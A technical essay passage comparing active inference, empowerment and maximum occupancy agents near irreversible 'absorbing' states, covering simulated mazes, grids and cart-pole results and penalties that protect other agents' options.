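In step 4, the agent repeats all five steps for each next action until it reaches its horizon, which produces a tree that branches at every action and observation. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) associates standard active inference with passing expected free energy forward through such a tree, from the present towards the ends of the branches, and sophisticated inference with passing it backward, so that later scores change the value of the first action.

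### A maze with a final choice

Friston and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated rat in a maze with three arms. Either the left or the right arm holds a reward, and the other holds a punishment, such as a foot shock. The lower arm holds a cue that correctly shows which side has the reward 95 percent of the time. Once the rat enters the left or right arm, it can't switch to the other, so both arms are absorbing for the rest of the trial. It can leave the lower arm freely.

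Each rat had 32 trials of two moves, starting in the centre. The reward was four nats better than the punishment, or about 55 times as preferred. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always on the left, and the rats could learn this across trials. In a second version, visiting the cue carried a mild penalty of one nat.

| Agent | Neutral cue | Mildly unpleasant cue |
|---|---|---|
| Looks two moves ahead | Reads the cue with confidence; goes straight to the left arm from trial 16 | Still reads the cue; goes straight to the left arm from trial 12 |
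| Looks one move ahead | Reads the cue, but is also drawn to stay in the centre; goes straight to the left arm from trial 10 | Stays in the centre throughout |
| Looks one move ahead, no credit for information | Reads the cue or stays in the centre by chance, until it has learned where the reward is | Not reported |

With the unpleasant cue, only the rat that looked two moves ahead could see that accepting slight unpleasantness now would lead to a better choice later. The other rat never entered an arm, so it received no punishments or rewards and kept both of its options open for all 32 trials. The rat that looked two moves ahead gave up one option in every trial, and did so on its first move once it had learned where the reward was.

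The experiment doesn't separate the effect of recursion from that of planning depth, because the comparison rats looked only one move ahead. A rat that chose among fixed sequences of two moves would have been a better comparison. Each result also comes from a single run, since the rats always took the action they rated most probable.

### What the cue is worth

To calculate the missing comparison, suppose the log preferences, relative to a neutral state, are +3 for the reward, −3 for the punishment and 0 for the centre and the cue. The calculation leaves out what the rat learns by entering an arm, because by then the rat can no longer use that information.

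A rat that enters an arm without reading the cue has an even chance of either outcome, so the choice is worth 0 on average. If it reads the cue first and follows it, the final choice is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3, or 2.7. A rat with fixed plans can't take this into account, because its plans are "cue, then left" and "cue, then right", and each ends in the wrong arm half the time. It values the cue only for the information gain, which is ln 2 minus the uncertainty that remains after a 95 percent reliable cue, or 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 nats.

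Both rats would read a free cue, but they would pay very different prices for it. The rat with fixed plans would pay up to 0.49 nats, and the recursive one up to 2.7 + 0.49, or 3.19. If the cue costs one nat, the first rat ignores it and the second reads it. Cooper and Velasquez give a general formula for such problems, in which the net benefit of one observation before a final choice between two equally likely states is

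(p − ½)(R⁺ − R⁻) − c + I

In this formula, p is the accuracy of the observation, c is its cost, I is its information gain, and R⁺ and R⁻ are the payoffs for a right and a wrong choice. With the maze's figures, the first term is 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, as before.

The cue matters this much only because the choice is final. If the rat could change arms after its first move, it could try the left arm first. It would average 0 on that move, see what the arm held, and be sure of 3 on the next. That is better than the 2.7 it would get by starting with the cue.

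The recursive rat also stops consulting the cue before it is certain where the reward is. A rat that goes straight to an arm collects that arm's payoff on both moves, whereas one that reads the cue first collects it only on the second. In this example, going straight to the left arm becomes the better plan once the rat is about 76 percent sure that the reward is there. The rat then gives up the right arm for the whole trial and can no longer discover a mistake in time to switch.

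### The value of waiting

Economists described this effect in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible projects such as building in a wild valley. If the decision-maker will know more later, building now gives up the chance to act on that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher called the benefit of keeping that chance by waiting "quasi-option value". A planner who replaces uncertain future outcomes with their average will miss this benefit and build too readily, much as the rat with fixed plans undervalues the cue.

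In the economists' problem, the agent usually learns more as time passes, whereas the rat has to seek information out. Cooper and Velasquez trace the broader idea to Ronald Howard, who formalised the value of information for decision analysis in 1966. In either setting, waiting is valuable only if the agent might learn something that would change its choice.

The agent learns nothing new as it moves through the world with four rooms and a vault, so recursive planning there only reproduces the result of scoring fixed plans. If the agent didn't know whether the vault was warm or cold and could find out by reading a note in room C, it would have a reason to wait, but only until it had read the note.

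How long an agent should go on learning can depend on how far ahead it looks. In the Tiger problem, for example, the agent can listen for the tiger before it opens a door, and each listen is right 85 percent of the time. Cooper and Velasquez ran 5,000 episodes with each kind of agent. The agent that looked one step ahead listened once before opening a door. It was right 84.6 percent of the time, and its average reward was −7.98. The agent that looked six steps ahead listened 4.28 times on average, was right 99.5 percent of the time and earned an average reward of +5.15.

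The short-sighted agent stops because a second listen alone would leave its overall chance of choosing correctly at 85 percent and incur another penalty. If the second listen agrees with the first, the agent opens the door it would have opened anyway. If they disagree, the agent is back to an even chance. A third listen can break the tie, but an agent has to look further ahead to see that.

The six-step agent in this comparison received no bonus for gaining information for its own sake. Adding that bonus, as active inference does, left the success rate at 99.5 percent and changed the reward only slightly, to +5.23. So in Tiger, the agent delays its irreversible choice because it plans several steps ahead, and the information bonus adds very little.

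Curiosity helps more when the horizon is too short for the problem. Cooper and Velasquez also hid a target in one of 64 cells and let agents make noisy scans before committing to a cell. All the agents looked only two steps ahead. Those that planned for reward alone found the target in 2.5 percent of episodes, while those that minimised expected free energy found it in 66.5 percent. Two steps are too few to show that a scan will eventually lead to reward, but agents that minimise expected free energy value the information gain immediately.

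The same credit for information can make an agent wait too long. In the maze, a second look at the cue would gain the rat about 0.12 nats of information without improving its choice of arm, so an agent that values information for its own sake would accept a small loss to take that look. Cooper and Velasquez found this kind of over-exploration in a simple two-state test where the penalty for a wrong choice was no larger than the reward for a right one. An active inference agent may therefore keep an option open slightly longer than is useful, but only while it still has something to learn.

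### How far ahead is far enough

Planning depth also matters when the agent has nothing to learn. Suppose an agent is in an ordinary state, one step from a trap it can never leave. A better state, where it can stay as long as it likes, is three steps away, through two more ordinary states. The agent's preference is 0.3 for the trap, 0.5 for the better state and 0.02 for each of ten ordinary states.

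The penalty per step is 1.20 nats in the trap, 0.69 in the better state and 3.91 in an ordinary state. The trap therefore has the lower total penalty at first, but the difference shrinks by 0.51 nats per step once the agent has reached the better state.

| Horizon (steps) | Total in the trap | Total via the better state | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.02 | 9.90 | Trap |
| 12 | 14.45 | 14.76 | Trap |
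| 13 | 15.65 | 15.45 | Better state |
| 20 | 24.08 | 20.30 | Better state |

The agent enters the trap at every horizon up to 12 and avoids it from 13 onwards. It switches because of the total over 13 steps, not because the trap locks. It would make the same choices at the same horizons if the trap were an ordinary room from which the better state was also three steps away. If a designer noticed the problem after the agent had entered and raised the horizon to 13, the agent would leave the ordinary room but could not leave the locked one.

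No single planning horizon is enough for every case. If the preferences were 0.39 for the trap and 0.41 for the better state, the agent would need a horizon of 121 steps to refuse the trap. If it preferred the trap to every other state, it would enter the trap at any horizon, and a longer horizon would only increase the advantage of entering.

Discounting can also cancel the benefit of planning further ahead. With an unlimited horizon and the original preferences, the agent avoids the trap only if its discount factor is above about 0.917. At 0.9, the two bad steps on the way to the better state outweigh everything that comes after them. Cooper and Velasquez measured a related effect in a diagnosis task, where the agent runs tests before naming one of four conditions. Without discounting, agents that minimised expected free energy had a success rate 7.8 percentage points higher than agents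 that planned for reward alone. Their lead shrank to 1.0 point at a discount factor of 0.95, and at 0.9 they were 1.6 points behind the reward-only agents.

Friston and colleagues found a critical planning horizon in a simulation without traps. A rat had to reach the centre of an eight-by-eight grid where some cells gave mild shocks. It knew where the shocks were and preferred cells closer to the centre. With a horizon of one or three, it stopped behind a barrier of shock cells near the centre, because every short excursion looked worse than staying put. With a horizon of four, it took the shortest path, an eight-move route.

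Planning four steps ahead was enough for an eight-step route because the preferences rose towards the centre and so guided the rat along the way. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent that prefers only the goal has to plan all eight steps to find the best first move. Graded preferences can therefore replace some planning depth, but preferences that rise towards a trap will also guide a short-sighted agent into it.

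### What optimality guarantees

Da Costa and colleagues prove that recursive planning is "Bellman optimal" over any finite horizon, meaning that no other way of choosing actions yields more expected reward from any state at any time. Standard active inference has this guarantee only for a horizon of one step. The proof for recursive planning assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world, infers hidden states exactly, and has preferences so strong that they assign probability only to the most rewarding states. They note that Friston and colleagues' scheme does not generally infer states exactly, so in practice its performance depends on how good its approximations are.

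Cooper and Velasquez restated this result in 2026 and added one of their own for problems where an agent observes and then commits. If rewards enter directly and the agent doesn't discount, minimising recursive expected free energy gives exactly the same choices as maximising reward plus information gain, with both measured in nats and weighted equally. Their result doesn't require extremely strong preferences. Because the agent is optimal for reward and information together, it can run more tests than the reward alone would justify.

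Neither result concerns the preservation of options. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives three conditions for this kind of recursion to work for an objective. First, a summary of the past, such as the agent's current belief, must be enough to predict what comes next. Second, the value of a whole path must break down into the value of one step combined with the value of the rest. Third, the way the agent averages over uncertain outcomes must be compatible with both the summary and the breakdown. An objective can meet all three conditions and still reward the agent for sitting in a locked vault.

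Friston and colleagues nevertheless argue that active inference includes empowerment. In an appendix, they write a version of free energy as risk minus the mutual information between the agent's plans and the states where those plans end. Minimising it favours having plans that end in different states, which they describe as avoiding situations with only one "escape route". They call empowerment the special case in which all plans are equally risky.

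That condition excludes most of the disputed cases, because the plans that matter near a trap are rarely equally risky. The quantity also differs from the empowerment of Klyubin and colleagues because it uses the probabilities that the agent actually gives its plans, whereas theirs uses the probabilities that would transmit the most information. An agent that has settled on one plan has no uncertainty about its plans, so the mutual information is zero even if several options are still open to it. Its empowerment in the original sense would be unchanged.

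Under the recursion, an extra option can make a state less attractive because the agent might choose badly there. Suppose a state offers one next action, with an expected free energy of 1 nat, and then a second action becomes available, with 3 nats. Friston and colleagues average over next actions according to how likely the agent is to take them. At the usual setting, the agent expects to take the worse action 12 percent of the time, so the average rises from 1 to 1.24 nats. But if the two actions lead to different states, the original state's one-step empowerment also rises, from zero to one bit.

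Standard active inference can give more weight to having many options than recursive planning does. In Da Costa and colleagues' description, the agent scores a first action by adding up exp(−G) over all the sequences that begin with it. Suppose one door leads to ten different follow-up actions, each with a total G of 2 nats, and another leads to a single follow-up with a total G of 1 nat. The first door scores 10 × e⁻², or 1.35, and the second scores e⁻¹, or 0.37, so the agent takes the first. A recursive agent that always picks the lowest G takes the second door, because the best plan goes through it.

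This preference for variety is unreliable because the sum counts sequences of actions rather than outcomes. If the second door leads to a trap where ten different actions all do nothing, that door scores 3.68 and the agent goes in. If the designer had modeled the same trap with one action instead of ten, the agent would avoid it.

### Branches the agent doesn't follow

A full tree quickly becomes too large to search. In the grid with 64 cells and five actions, Friston and colleagues count about 10 billion paths for a horizon of four and about a quadrillion for six. Their agent examines only a few hundred because it stops following a branch when the probability of an action or outcome falls below a threshold, which they set at 1/16.

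Paul and colleagues warn that an agent that prunes in this way may miss preferred observations deeper in the tree, so the optimality guarantee no longer holds. Pruning should also hide rare disasters, though this is an inference from the formula and not a reported result. The risk term for the next step covers all the states the agent predicts, including unlikely ones. But pruning removes the steps that would follow the unlikely states, and if one of those states is absorbing, nearly all of the harm comes in those later steps.

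Suppose a shortcut has a 5 percent chance of dropping the agent into a pit it can never leave, and the agent's preference for the pit is a million times lower than for an ordinary state. Each step in the pit then carries a penalty 13.8 nats larger than a step elsewhere. Over ten steps, the pit adds 0.05 × 138, or 6.9 nats, to the shortcut's expected penalty. If the agent drops the branch after the first step, it counts only 0.05 × 13.8, or 0.69 nats. If the shortcut otherwise reduces the penalty by 2 nats, the agent should refuse it, but an agent that prunes the branch accepts because it ignores the other nine steps in the pit.

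A longer planning horizon makes this error larger. At 100 steps, the true expected cost is 69 nats, but the pruning agent still counts only 0.69. The danger also grows with repetition, because each use of the shortcut falls below the threshold on its own, and after 14 uses the agent is more likely than not to be in the pit.

The maze experiment could not have revealed this problem because each trial ended after the second move, which left no later consequences for pruning to ignore. A rat that follows a 95 percent cue has a 5 percent chance of ending up in the wrong arm, which is just below the threshold. If the rat had to spend another fifty moves in that arm, pruning could leave nearly all of the harm from a misleading cue out of the calculation.

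A designer could exempt absorbing states from pruning, or set the threshold by probability multiplied by possible loss, but both require knowing in advance where the large losses are. Paul and colleagues instead avoid the forward search. They start at the last step and work backwards, storing the expected free energy of each action in a table and using it to score the step before. For a problem with 100 states, eight actions and 15 steps, they estimate that the forward search would take about 3.5 × 10⁴³ calculations. The computation in their method grows only in proportion to the number of steps, states and actions, and each table entry averages over every outcome, however unlikely. Value iteration, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used for their agents in the grid with food sources, also includes the full loss from a rare death.

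## How simulated agents behave near absorbing states

The arguments so far rest on formulas and small worked examples. Rubén Moreno-Bote and several collaborators at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona have also compared empowerment and active inference agents in simulated worlds where the agents can die. They included an agent of their own, which follows the maximum occupancy principle.

### The maximum occupancy principle

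The maximum occupancy principle is the proposal that agents maximise the entropy of their future paths of actions and states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that animals eat so that they can keep exploring, which reverses the common view that they explore to find food. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats thirst as a temporary drive that serves the lasting aim of moving about.

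The value of a state s is

V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

Here H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the state that action leads to. The weights α and β set how much each counts, and γ is the discount factor. In a deterministic world the second entropy is zero, so only the variety of the agent's actions matters. In a stochastic world, a positive β rewards unpredictable results, whereas such results reduce the agent's control and so lower its empowerment. With a negative β, the formula approximates empowerment.

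Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive entropy by requiring that the gain from a step depend only on its probability, fall smoothly as that probability rises, and add up along a path. Only −ln p, multiplied by some positive constant, meets these requirements, and its average is entropy. Additivity also implies that C(1), the gain from a step with probability 1, is zero. Two such steps in a row make a path that also has probability 1, so C(1) must equal C(1) + C(1).

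An absorbing state has a value of zero. The agent has only one action there, with one possible result, so every later step is certain and adds no entropy. No state can have a lower value, because entropy is never negative.

In the world with four rooms and a vault, suppose γ is 0.9, α is 1, and the only action in the vault is to do nothing. An agent with four choices at every step has a value of ln 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 13.9 nats. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(γV), where V is the value of the next state. In room A, each room is 262,144 times as likely as the vault, so the agent enters the vault on about one in a million turns there. If γ were 0.5, it would enter on about 6 percent of them. The vault adds about a millionth of a nat to the value of room A, whereas it added 0.32 bits to the room's one-step empowerment.

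This agent does not avoid moves merely because they are irreversible. If the one-way door in room D leads to a garden of eight plots, the agent has eight choices per step in the garden but four in most of the rooms. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it leaves for the garden on about 70 percent of its turns in D. Moving γ closer to 1 raises that share towards 80 percent, whereas a longer horizon made the empowerment-maximising agent stay.

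The agent's aversion to traps also depends on how many actions the modeller allows inside them. Suppose the vault had four levers with no effect instead of a single action. The agent could vary its choice of lever forever, so each step inside would be worth ln 4 nats, as in an ordinary room. With γ at 0.9, it would lock itself in on about 15 percent of its turns in A. The vault's empowerment would still be zero because the levers change nothing.

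### Four rooms with food

The main test world of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues has four rooms, each five by five cells, connected by narrow openings. Each room has food in one corner. At each step, the agent can move in any of eight directions or stay put. Every step uses one unit of energy, and food restores some (10 units in the main runs). The agent can store up to 100 units and dies when it has none left. The agents know the layout and always see their full state, so they have nothing to learn.

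The maximum occupancy agent had a discount of 0.99, and its objective included only the entropy of its actions. It eventually entered all four rooms and, unless the food was very meagre, visited every cell. When its energy was low, it headed for food with little or no variation in its route.

The empowerment agent maximised five-step empowerment. It favoured the middle of a room, where it could reach many different cells, but went to the food when its energy ran low and then returned. The layout suited its short horizon because the middle of a room is two diagonal steps from the food, so the agent could still get there after hunger had begun to reduce its options.

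The active inference agent planned 200 steps ahead and settled on a food source that it preferred only very slightly. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that such an agent has no reason to vary its behaviour except to break ties. Its score for a mixture of two actions is the average of their scores, so mixing them can never score higher than always taking the better one. The settings listed for this world mention only the preference for food. But without that preference the agent would have maximised survival, which implies that it also had a lower preference for death.

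Random moves alone do not explain why the maximum occupancy agent ranged so widely. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran an agent that was rewarded for staying alive and made 45 percent of its choices at random. It lived as long as the maximum occupancy agent but lingered near one food source. A third agent, which moved entirely at random, died before exploring much of the grid.

In another simulated world, a mouse has to leave its home to eat while a cat chases it, and it dies if the cat catches it or its energy runs out. The maximum occupancy mouse ran from the cat when well fed and risked capture when close to starving. It often led the cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food, going clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for survival went clockwise on up to 90 percent of its circuits. This test did not include empowerment or active inference agents.

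### A cart and a pole

An agent balancing a pole on a cart can push the cart strongly or weakly to either side, or not push it. The maximum occupancy agent used much of the track and kept the pole swinging from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. They call its behaviour "somewhat risky" because it sometimes came close to the ends of the track.

The empowerment agent kept the pole nearly upright. It maximised empowerment over three steps, holding each push for ten ticks of 0.02 seconds, so it planned 0.6 seconds ahead. An upright pole is unstable, so slightly different pushes soon lead to very different positions, which gives the agent more control over the outcome. Here the point of greatest control happens to be far from the absorbing states, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. In the world with the vault, a one-step agent had the most empowerment in the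 room next to the trap.

The active inference agent had no preference among living states but preferred all of them to death. It also kept the pole away from large angles, and with a longer horizon it came to behave like an agent rewarded only for survival. An upright pole is the safest position, so the two agents behaved similarly for different reasons. The test therefore cannot distinguish avoiding death from seeking control.

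Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, report that for both a grid and a cart, empowerment and active inference agents kept to a small set of states and actions, while maximum occupancy agents did not. This is good evidence about how varied the behaviour was, but variety is very close to what a maximum occupancy agent maximises, so this measure favours that agent. The agents' horizons also differed. In the grid, the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, the active inference agent looked 200 ahead, and the maximum occupancy agent had an effective horizon of about 100.

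Agents that also value unpredictable results can put themselves in danger. In one version of the cart world, pushes sometimes failed on the right half of the track. The agent spent more time there as it gave more weight to the entropy of outcomes, and under some settings it survived for much less time. In a version of the four-room world where one room moved the agent at random, a far-sighted agent mostly stayed out of that room because it could not reliably reach food from there.

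### An agent indifferent to death

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested an agent whose only aim was to stay close to a uniform policy, one that takes every available action equally often. Its score at each step was the entropy of its choice minus the logarithm of the number of available actions. The best possible score was zero, which the agent got by acting at random when it had nine actions and also got when it was dead and had only one. It therefore had no reason to stay alive, moved at random everywhere, and died very quickly.

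The table compares three ways of scoring a step, in nats, for an agent that acts at random while alive.

| What the agent maximises | Alive, nine actions | Dead, one action |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of its actions | 2.20 | 0 |
| Closeness to a uniform policy over the available actions | 0 | 0 |
| Closeness to a uniform policy over all nine actions | 0 | −2.20 |

The last row is the first with 2.20 subtracted from both entries. This leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so it would behave like a maximum occupancy agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues object that it is hard to justify comparing a dead agent with a policy that uses actions it no longer has. Still, the comparison shows that a preference for random action is not enough to make the agent avoid death, which it does only if its score falls when it has fewer actions.

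### Two uncertain food sources

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote repeated the comparison in the five-by-five grid where the agent cannot see from a distance whether food is available. At each step, a full food source has a 20 percent chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20 percent chance of refilling. They also ran a version in which a visit can change the chance of emptying, but the listed settings use 20 percent for that chance too, so this version adds little as a check.

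The empowerment agent went to one source and explored only a little around it. Its horizon was again five steps, and the sources were eight moves apart, so it could not take the other one into account. A ten-step horizon would have been long enough, but would have required comparing 9.8 million action sequences in each state instead of 3,125.

The active inference agent survived for an average of 539 steps at an inverse temperature of 0.5 and 4,883 steps at 10. Inverse temperature sets how consistently the agent takes its best action. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used the intermediate penalty for death in all of these runs.

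The longer-lived agents used less of the grid. At settings up to 1, an agent typically visited 22 or 23 of the 25 cells and reached both food sources in at least 80 percent of runs. At 2.5, it reached the second source in only 5 percent of runs. At 10, it spent 99.8 percent of its time on a single source and typically visited six cells in its lifetime. The entropy of its positions fell from 2.7 nats at 0.5, equivalent to spreading its time evenly over about 15 cells, to 0.7 nats at 10, equivalent to about two cells.

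Even an agent that never leaves a food source can starve, because the source may stay empty for too long. A full store lasts 30 steps without food. Each time a source empties, it has about a 1 in 650 chance of staying empty that long, so no agent in this world can survive indefinitely.

At an inverse temperature of 0.8, the active inference agent lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent and varied its actions about as much, but the two used the grid differently.

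| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time standing on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

The maximum occupancy agent made more trips than the active inference agent at any setting. Above about 15 units of energy it wandered between the food sources, and below that it headed for food. The active inference agent also acted more randomly when well fed, but it tended to return to the food sources because ambiguity was low there. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote matched the agents for lifespan, so this comparison is better evidence of a real difference than the earlier one, which used horizons as unequal as 5 and 200 steps.

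However, the figures measure how much of the grid each agent used, not how much it could have used. An agent on a food source with a full store can still walk to any cell. The most cautious active inference agent survived nine times as long as the most erratic one, so it kept that ability nine times as long. It hardly moved, and so exercised its options less than the maximum occupancy agent did, but it did more to preserve them.

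### Are the three objectives the same?

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer's reply to the first set of simulations, argues that all three kinds of agent maximise entropy under a constraint. An empowerment maximiser favours varied actions, but only if they have predictable effects. An active inference agent keeps its predicted states as varied as its preferences allow. The maximum occupancy agent appears to have no constraint.

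Kiefer argues that maximum occupancy agents stay alive because of an implicit constraint in how the modeller sets up the world. The simulations treat death as a state with no entropy. In reality, a dying body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, and the entropy of the whole system rises. An agent that valued entropy wherever it occurred ought to find death attractive. Maximum occupancy agents avoid it because the modeller has separated their actions from the rest of the world and decided that death removes those actions. On this account, active inference and maximum occupancy differ mainly in whether the constraint is explicit.

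Suppose the vault contains a screen that shows a random number from 1 to 6 at each step, and the agent weights the entropy of its actions and the entropy of their results equally. The screen provides ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of entropy per step, while a choice among four rooms provides 1.39. The agent would enter the vault, although it could never leave or influence anything again. With the screen, the vault is no longer strictly an absorbing state, because the number keeps changing. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote avoid such cases by giving no weight to the entropy of results and fixing the value of death at zero.

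The constraint can also do its work in an active inference agent. Kiefer points to a version of the theory in which the agent minimises

F = E[G(π)] − H(Q(π))

where Q(π) is the probability it gives to each plan. The second term rewards the agent for keeping many plans in play. Suppose such an agent likes the vault exactly as much as each room and plans ten steps ahead from room A. Every plan has the same G, so the agent maximises only the entropy of its plans and makes every possible sequence of actions equally likely. If it enters the vault at once, it has one way to continue. If it goes to a room, it has at least 4⁹, or 262,144. It therefore enters the vault on its first move less than once in a million times, much like the maximum occupancy agent, without any preference against it. If the vault had four useless levers, entering it would also leave 262,144 ways to continue, and most of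 this reluctance would disappear.

Kiefer also criticised the first simulations. The agents saw everything, so the part of active inference that deals with uncertainty had no effect, and by default the maximum occupancy agent counted only the entropy of its actions. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote addressed the first criticism by hiding the state of the food, but they did not test the version of active inference that rewards varied plans. Their active inference agent chose partly at random, but it placed no value on having varied choices in the future. The observed difference in variety may therefore partly reflect which version of active inference they chose.

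Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The Barcelona researchers proposed the maximum occupancy principle, and Kiefer was employed and funded by VERSES, a company that develops active inference systems. But they agree on a good deal. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept that both objectives combine a pressure to explore with a pressure to survive. Kiefer accepts that preferences can change behaviour substantially and that an agent committed to a specific goal stops keeping its options open.

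A shared mathematical form does not determine how an agent will behave near an absorbing state. An explicit constraint is a preference, so a designer can set it to favour entering that state. The implicit constraint cannot be set this way, though useless levers or a random screen can accidentally defeat it.

### A preference for the trap

None of these comparisons deliberately gave an active inference agent a preference for an absorbing state, so they do not test the case where it should behave most differently from an agent that maximises empowerment over a long horizon. In the main runs, the active inference agents had a reason to avoid death, so the simulations show only how they avoided it. The closest case is a side experiment in which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the penalty for death to zero. Some agents then came to rate near-starvation above a full store, but that preference was a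 by-product of the scoring rather than a specified goal.

Friston and colleagues' simulated rats entered maze arms they could not leave, because they preferred what they expected to find there. But each trial ended after two moves, so a rat was confined for at most one more move. There were no empowerment-maximising rats to compare them with.

The worlds in which all three kinds of agent have been tested together are also very small. The four-room world has 10,504 states, counting every combination of position and energy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did, however, train a maximum occupancy agent to control a simulated four-legged robot, which dies if it falls. The agent learned to walk, spin and jump, and when it also needed food, it went straight to the food before wandering off again. The only other agent in that test earned a reward for survival and spent long periods almost motionless.

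The four-room world is large enough for the missing test, in which a designer would give zero energy a higher preference than any living state and leave everything else unchanged. If the earlier calculations are right, the active inference agent would avoid food until it starved. The empowerment and maximum occupancy agents would behave as before, because they have no preferences to change.

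## Whose options are preserved

In most of the worlds discussed so far, only one agent had options to lose. An agent that shares its world with people can keep all of its own options and still permanently destroy theirs. Empowerment, relative reachability and AUP all measure what the agent itself can do, so they may not reflect this loss.

### The only key

This example is the author's own. An agent and a neighbour share a hall with four spots, and each can stay put or step to any other spot. A key is within reach of all four spots, and whoever takes it keeps it for good. The holder can enter a storeroom, where one step leads to any of four front bays and a second step to any of eight back bays. The agent and the neighbour each perceive only their own position. The table shows how many positions each can reach in two steps if the other does nothing, and their empowerment in bits.

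| | Agent | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Key on the wall | 8 (3) | 8 (3) |
| Agent has taken the key | 16 (4) | 4 (2) |

An agent that maximises two-step empowerment takes the key at once. It gains one bit, and the neighbour permanently loses one.

A longer horizon removes the agent's reason to take the key but gives it no reason to leave the key on the wall. With a horizon of three or more steps, the agent and its neighbour each have 4 bits of empowerment while the key is there. If the agent takes the key, it still has 4 bits, but the neighbour drops to 2.

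If the agent can also perceive the key, it has a reason to wait. It can then reach 20 situations, four with the key on the wall and 16 with the key in its possession, and it loses 0.32 bits by taking the key. Once the neighbour reaches for the key, the agent no longer has a reason to wait, because it would have 4 bits if it took the key first and 2 if it didn't.

### The agent's abilities as a stand-in

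*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a preprint from November 2026, criticises future-task rewards and AUP for protecting only "the agent's own options". *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) had already drawn the same contrast. In the example, if the state records where the key is, relative reachability penalises taking it by 4/20, or 0.2, whether the neighbour depends on the storeroom or has no use for it.

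One possible defence of preserving the agent's abilities is that they are a proxy for everyone's. A smashed machine, for instance, is useless to both the robot and its owner. Overman and Bayati describe similar reasoning behind AUP, in which an action that greatly affects many auxiliary goals probably affects the true goal too.

The agent's reachable states can also describe other people. If the state records the neighbour's position and the neighbour sometimes visits the storeroom, the agent can reach "neighbour in the storeroom" by waiting. Taking the key makes that state unreachable, so relative reachability penalises taking the key. But the penalty covers only what the neighbour would actually do. If the neighbour is free to enter the storeroom but never does, losing that freedom adds no penalty.

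Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested how well an agent's own abilities serve as a stand-in for those of other agents. In a simulated kitchen, one agent prepares a meal and another uses the kitchen afterwards. They compared a first agent that ignores the future, one that considers what it could do next itself (a simplified future-task method, without the reference agent), and one that considers what the next agent could do. The table shows the extra steps for the first agent, then for the next one.

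| Scenario | Ignores the future | Considers its own abilities | Considers the next agent's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, blocked | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next agent has an allergy | 0, blocked | 1, blocked | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next agent is shorter | 0, blocked | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next agent needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, the agent's own abilities can stand in for the next agent's because both agents have the same abilities. In the peanut scenario, the agent that considers its own abilities wipes down the kitchen, which would be enough for itself, but the next agent needs it disinfected. In the salt scenario, the tall agent may put the salt on a top shelf that the next agent takes longer to reach. The researchers designed these scenarios to bring out such differences and told the considerate agent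 exactly what the next agent would value.

The gap could be much wider between machines and people. A robot that doesn't breathe could fill a house with carbon monoxide and still do every task it could do before.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an agent that estimates how an action affects someone else from the reward it would get in that person's position. This method accounts for the other person's position but assumes that the person and the agent find at least some of the same things rewarding.

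### Penalties for harming others

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead add a term for other agents' prospects to the acting agent's reward. Let r be the agent's own reward and s′ the state after its latest action. Its reward is α₁r until it finishes, and at the last step it becomes

α₁ r + γ α₂ F(s′)

F scores how well others could do from s′, the state the agent leaves behind, and α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. Let V(s′) be the total reward another agent can expect from s′. F can be the average of V(s′) over the possible agents and goals, or the lowest V(s′) among them. A third version averages the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so it penalises the agent for making others worse off but gives it no credit for making them better off.

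How the agent combines the other agents' values determines whose options it protects. In one experiment, six agents with separate entrances all want to play with the same doll, and the first agent has to decide where to leave it. If it uses the average value, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it uses the lowest value, it minimises the distance for the farthest agent. If it avoids making any other agent worse off, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one of them. An agent that considers only its own future leaves the doll at its own entrance.

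In the 2021 version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues run a test much like the key example. Two agents each have to make a box in a factory, and both need the only key to get in. The table shows their rewards when α₁ is 1.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | Acting agent | Other agent | What the acting agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Uses the key first, then returns it |
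| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent use the key first |

The acting agent loses 1 by returning the key and the other agent gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. A very small concern for others is enough to prevent the worst outcome. The acting agent loses 8 by waiting for the other agent, which gains 8, so the second threshold is 1.

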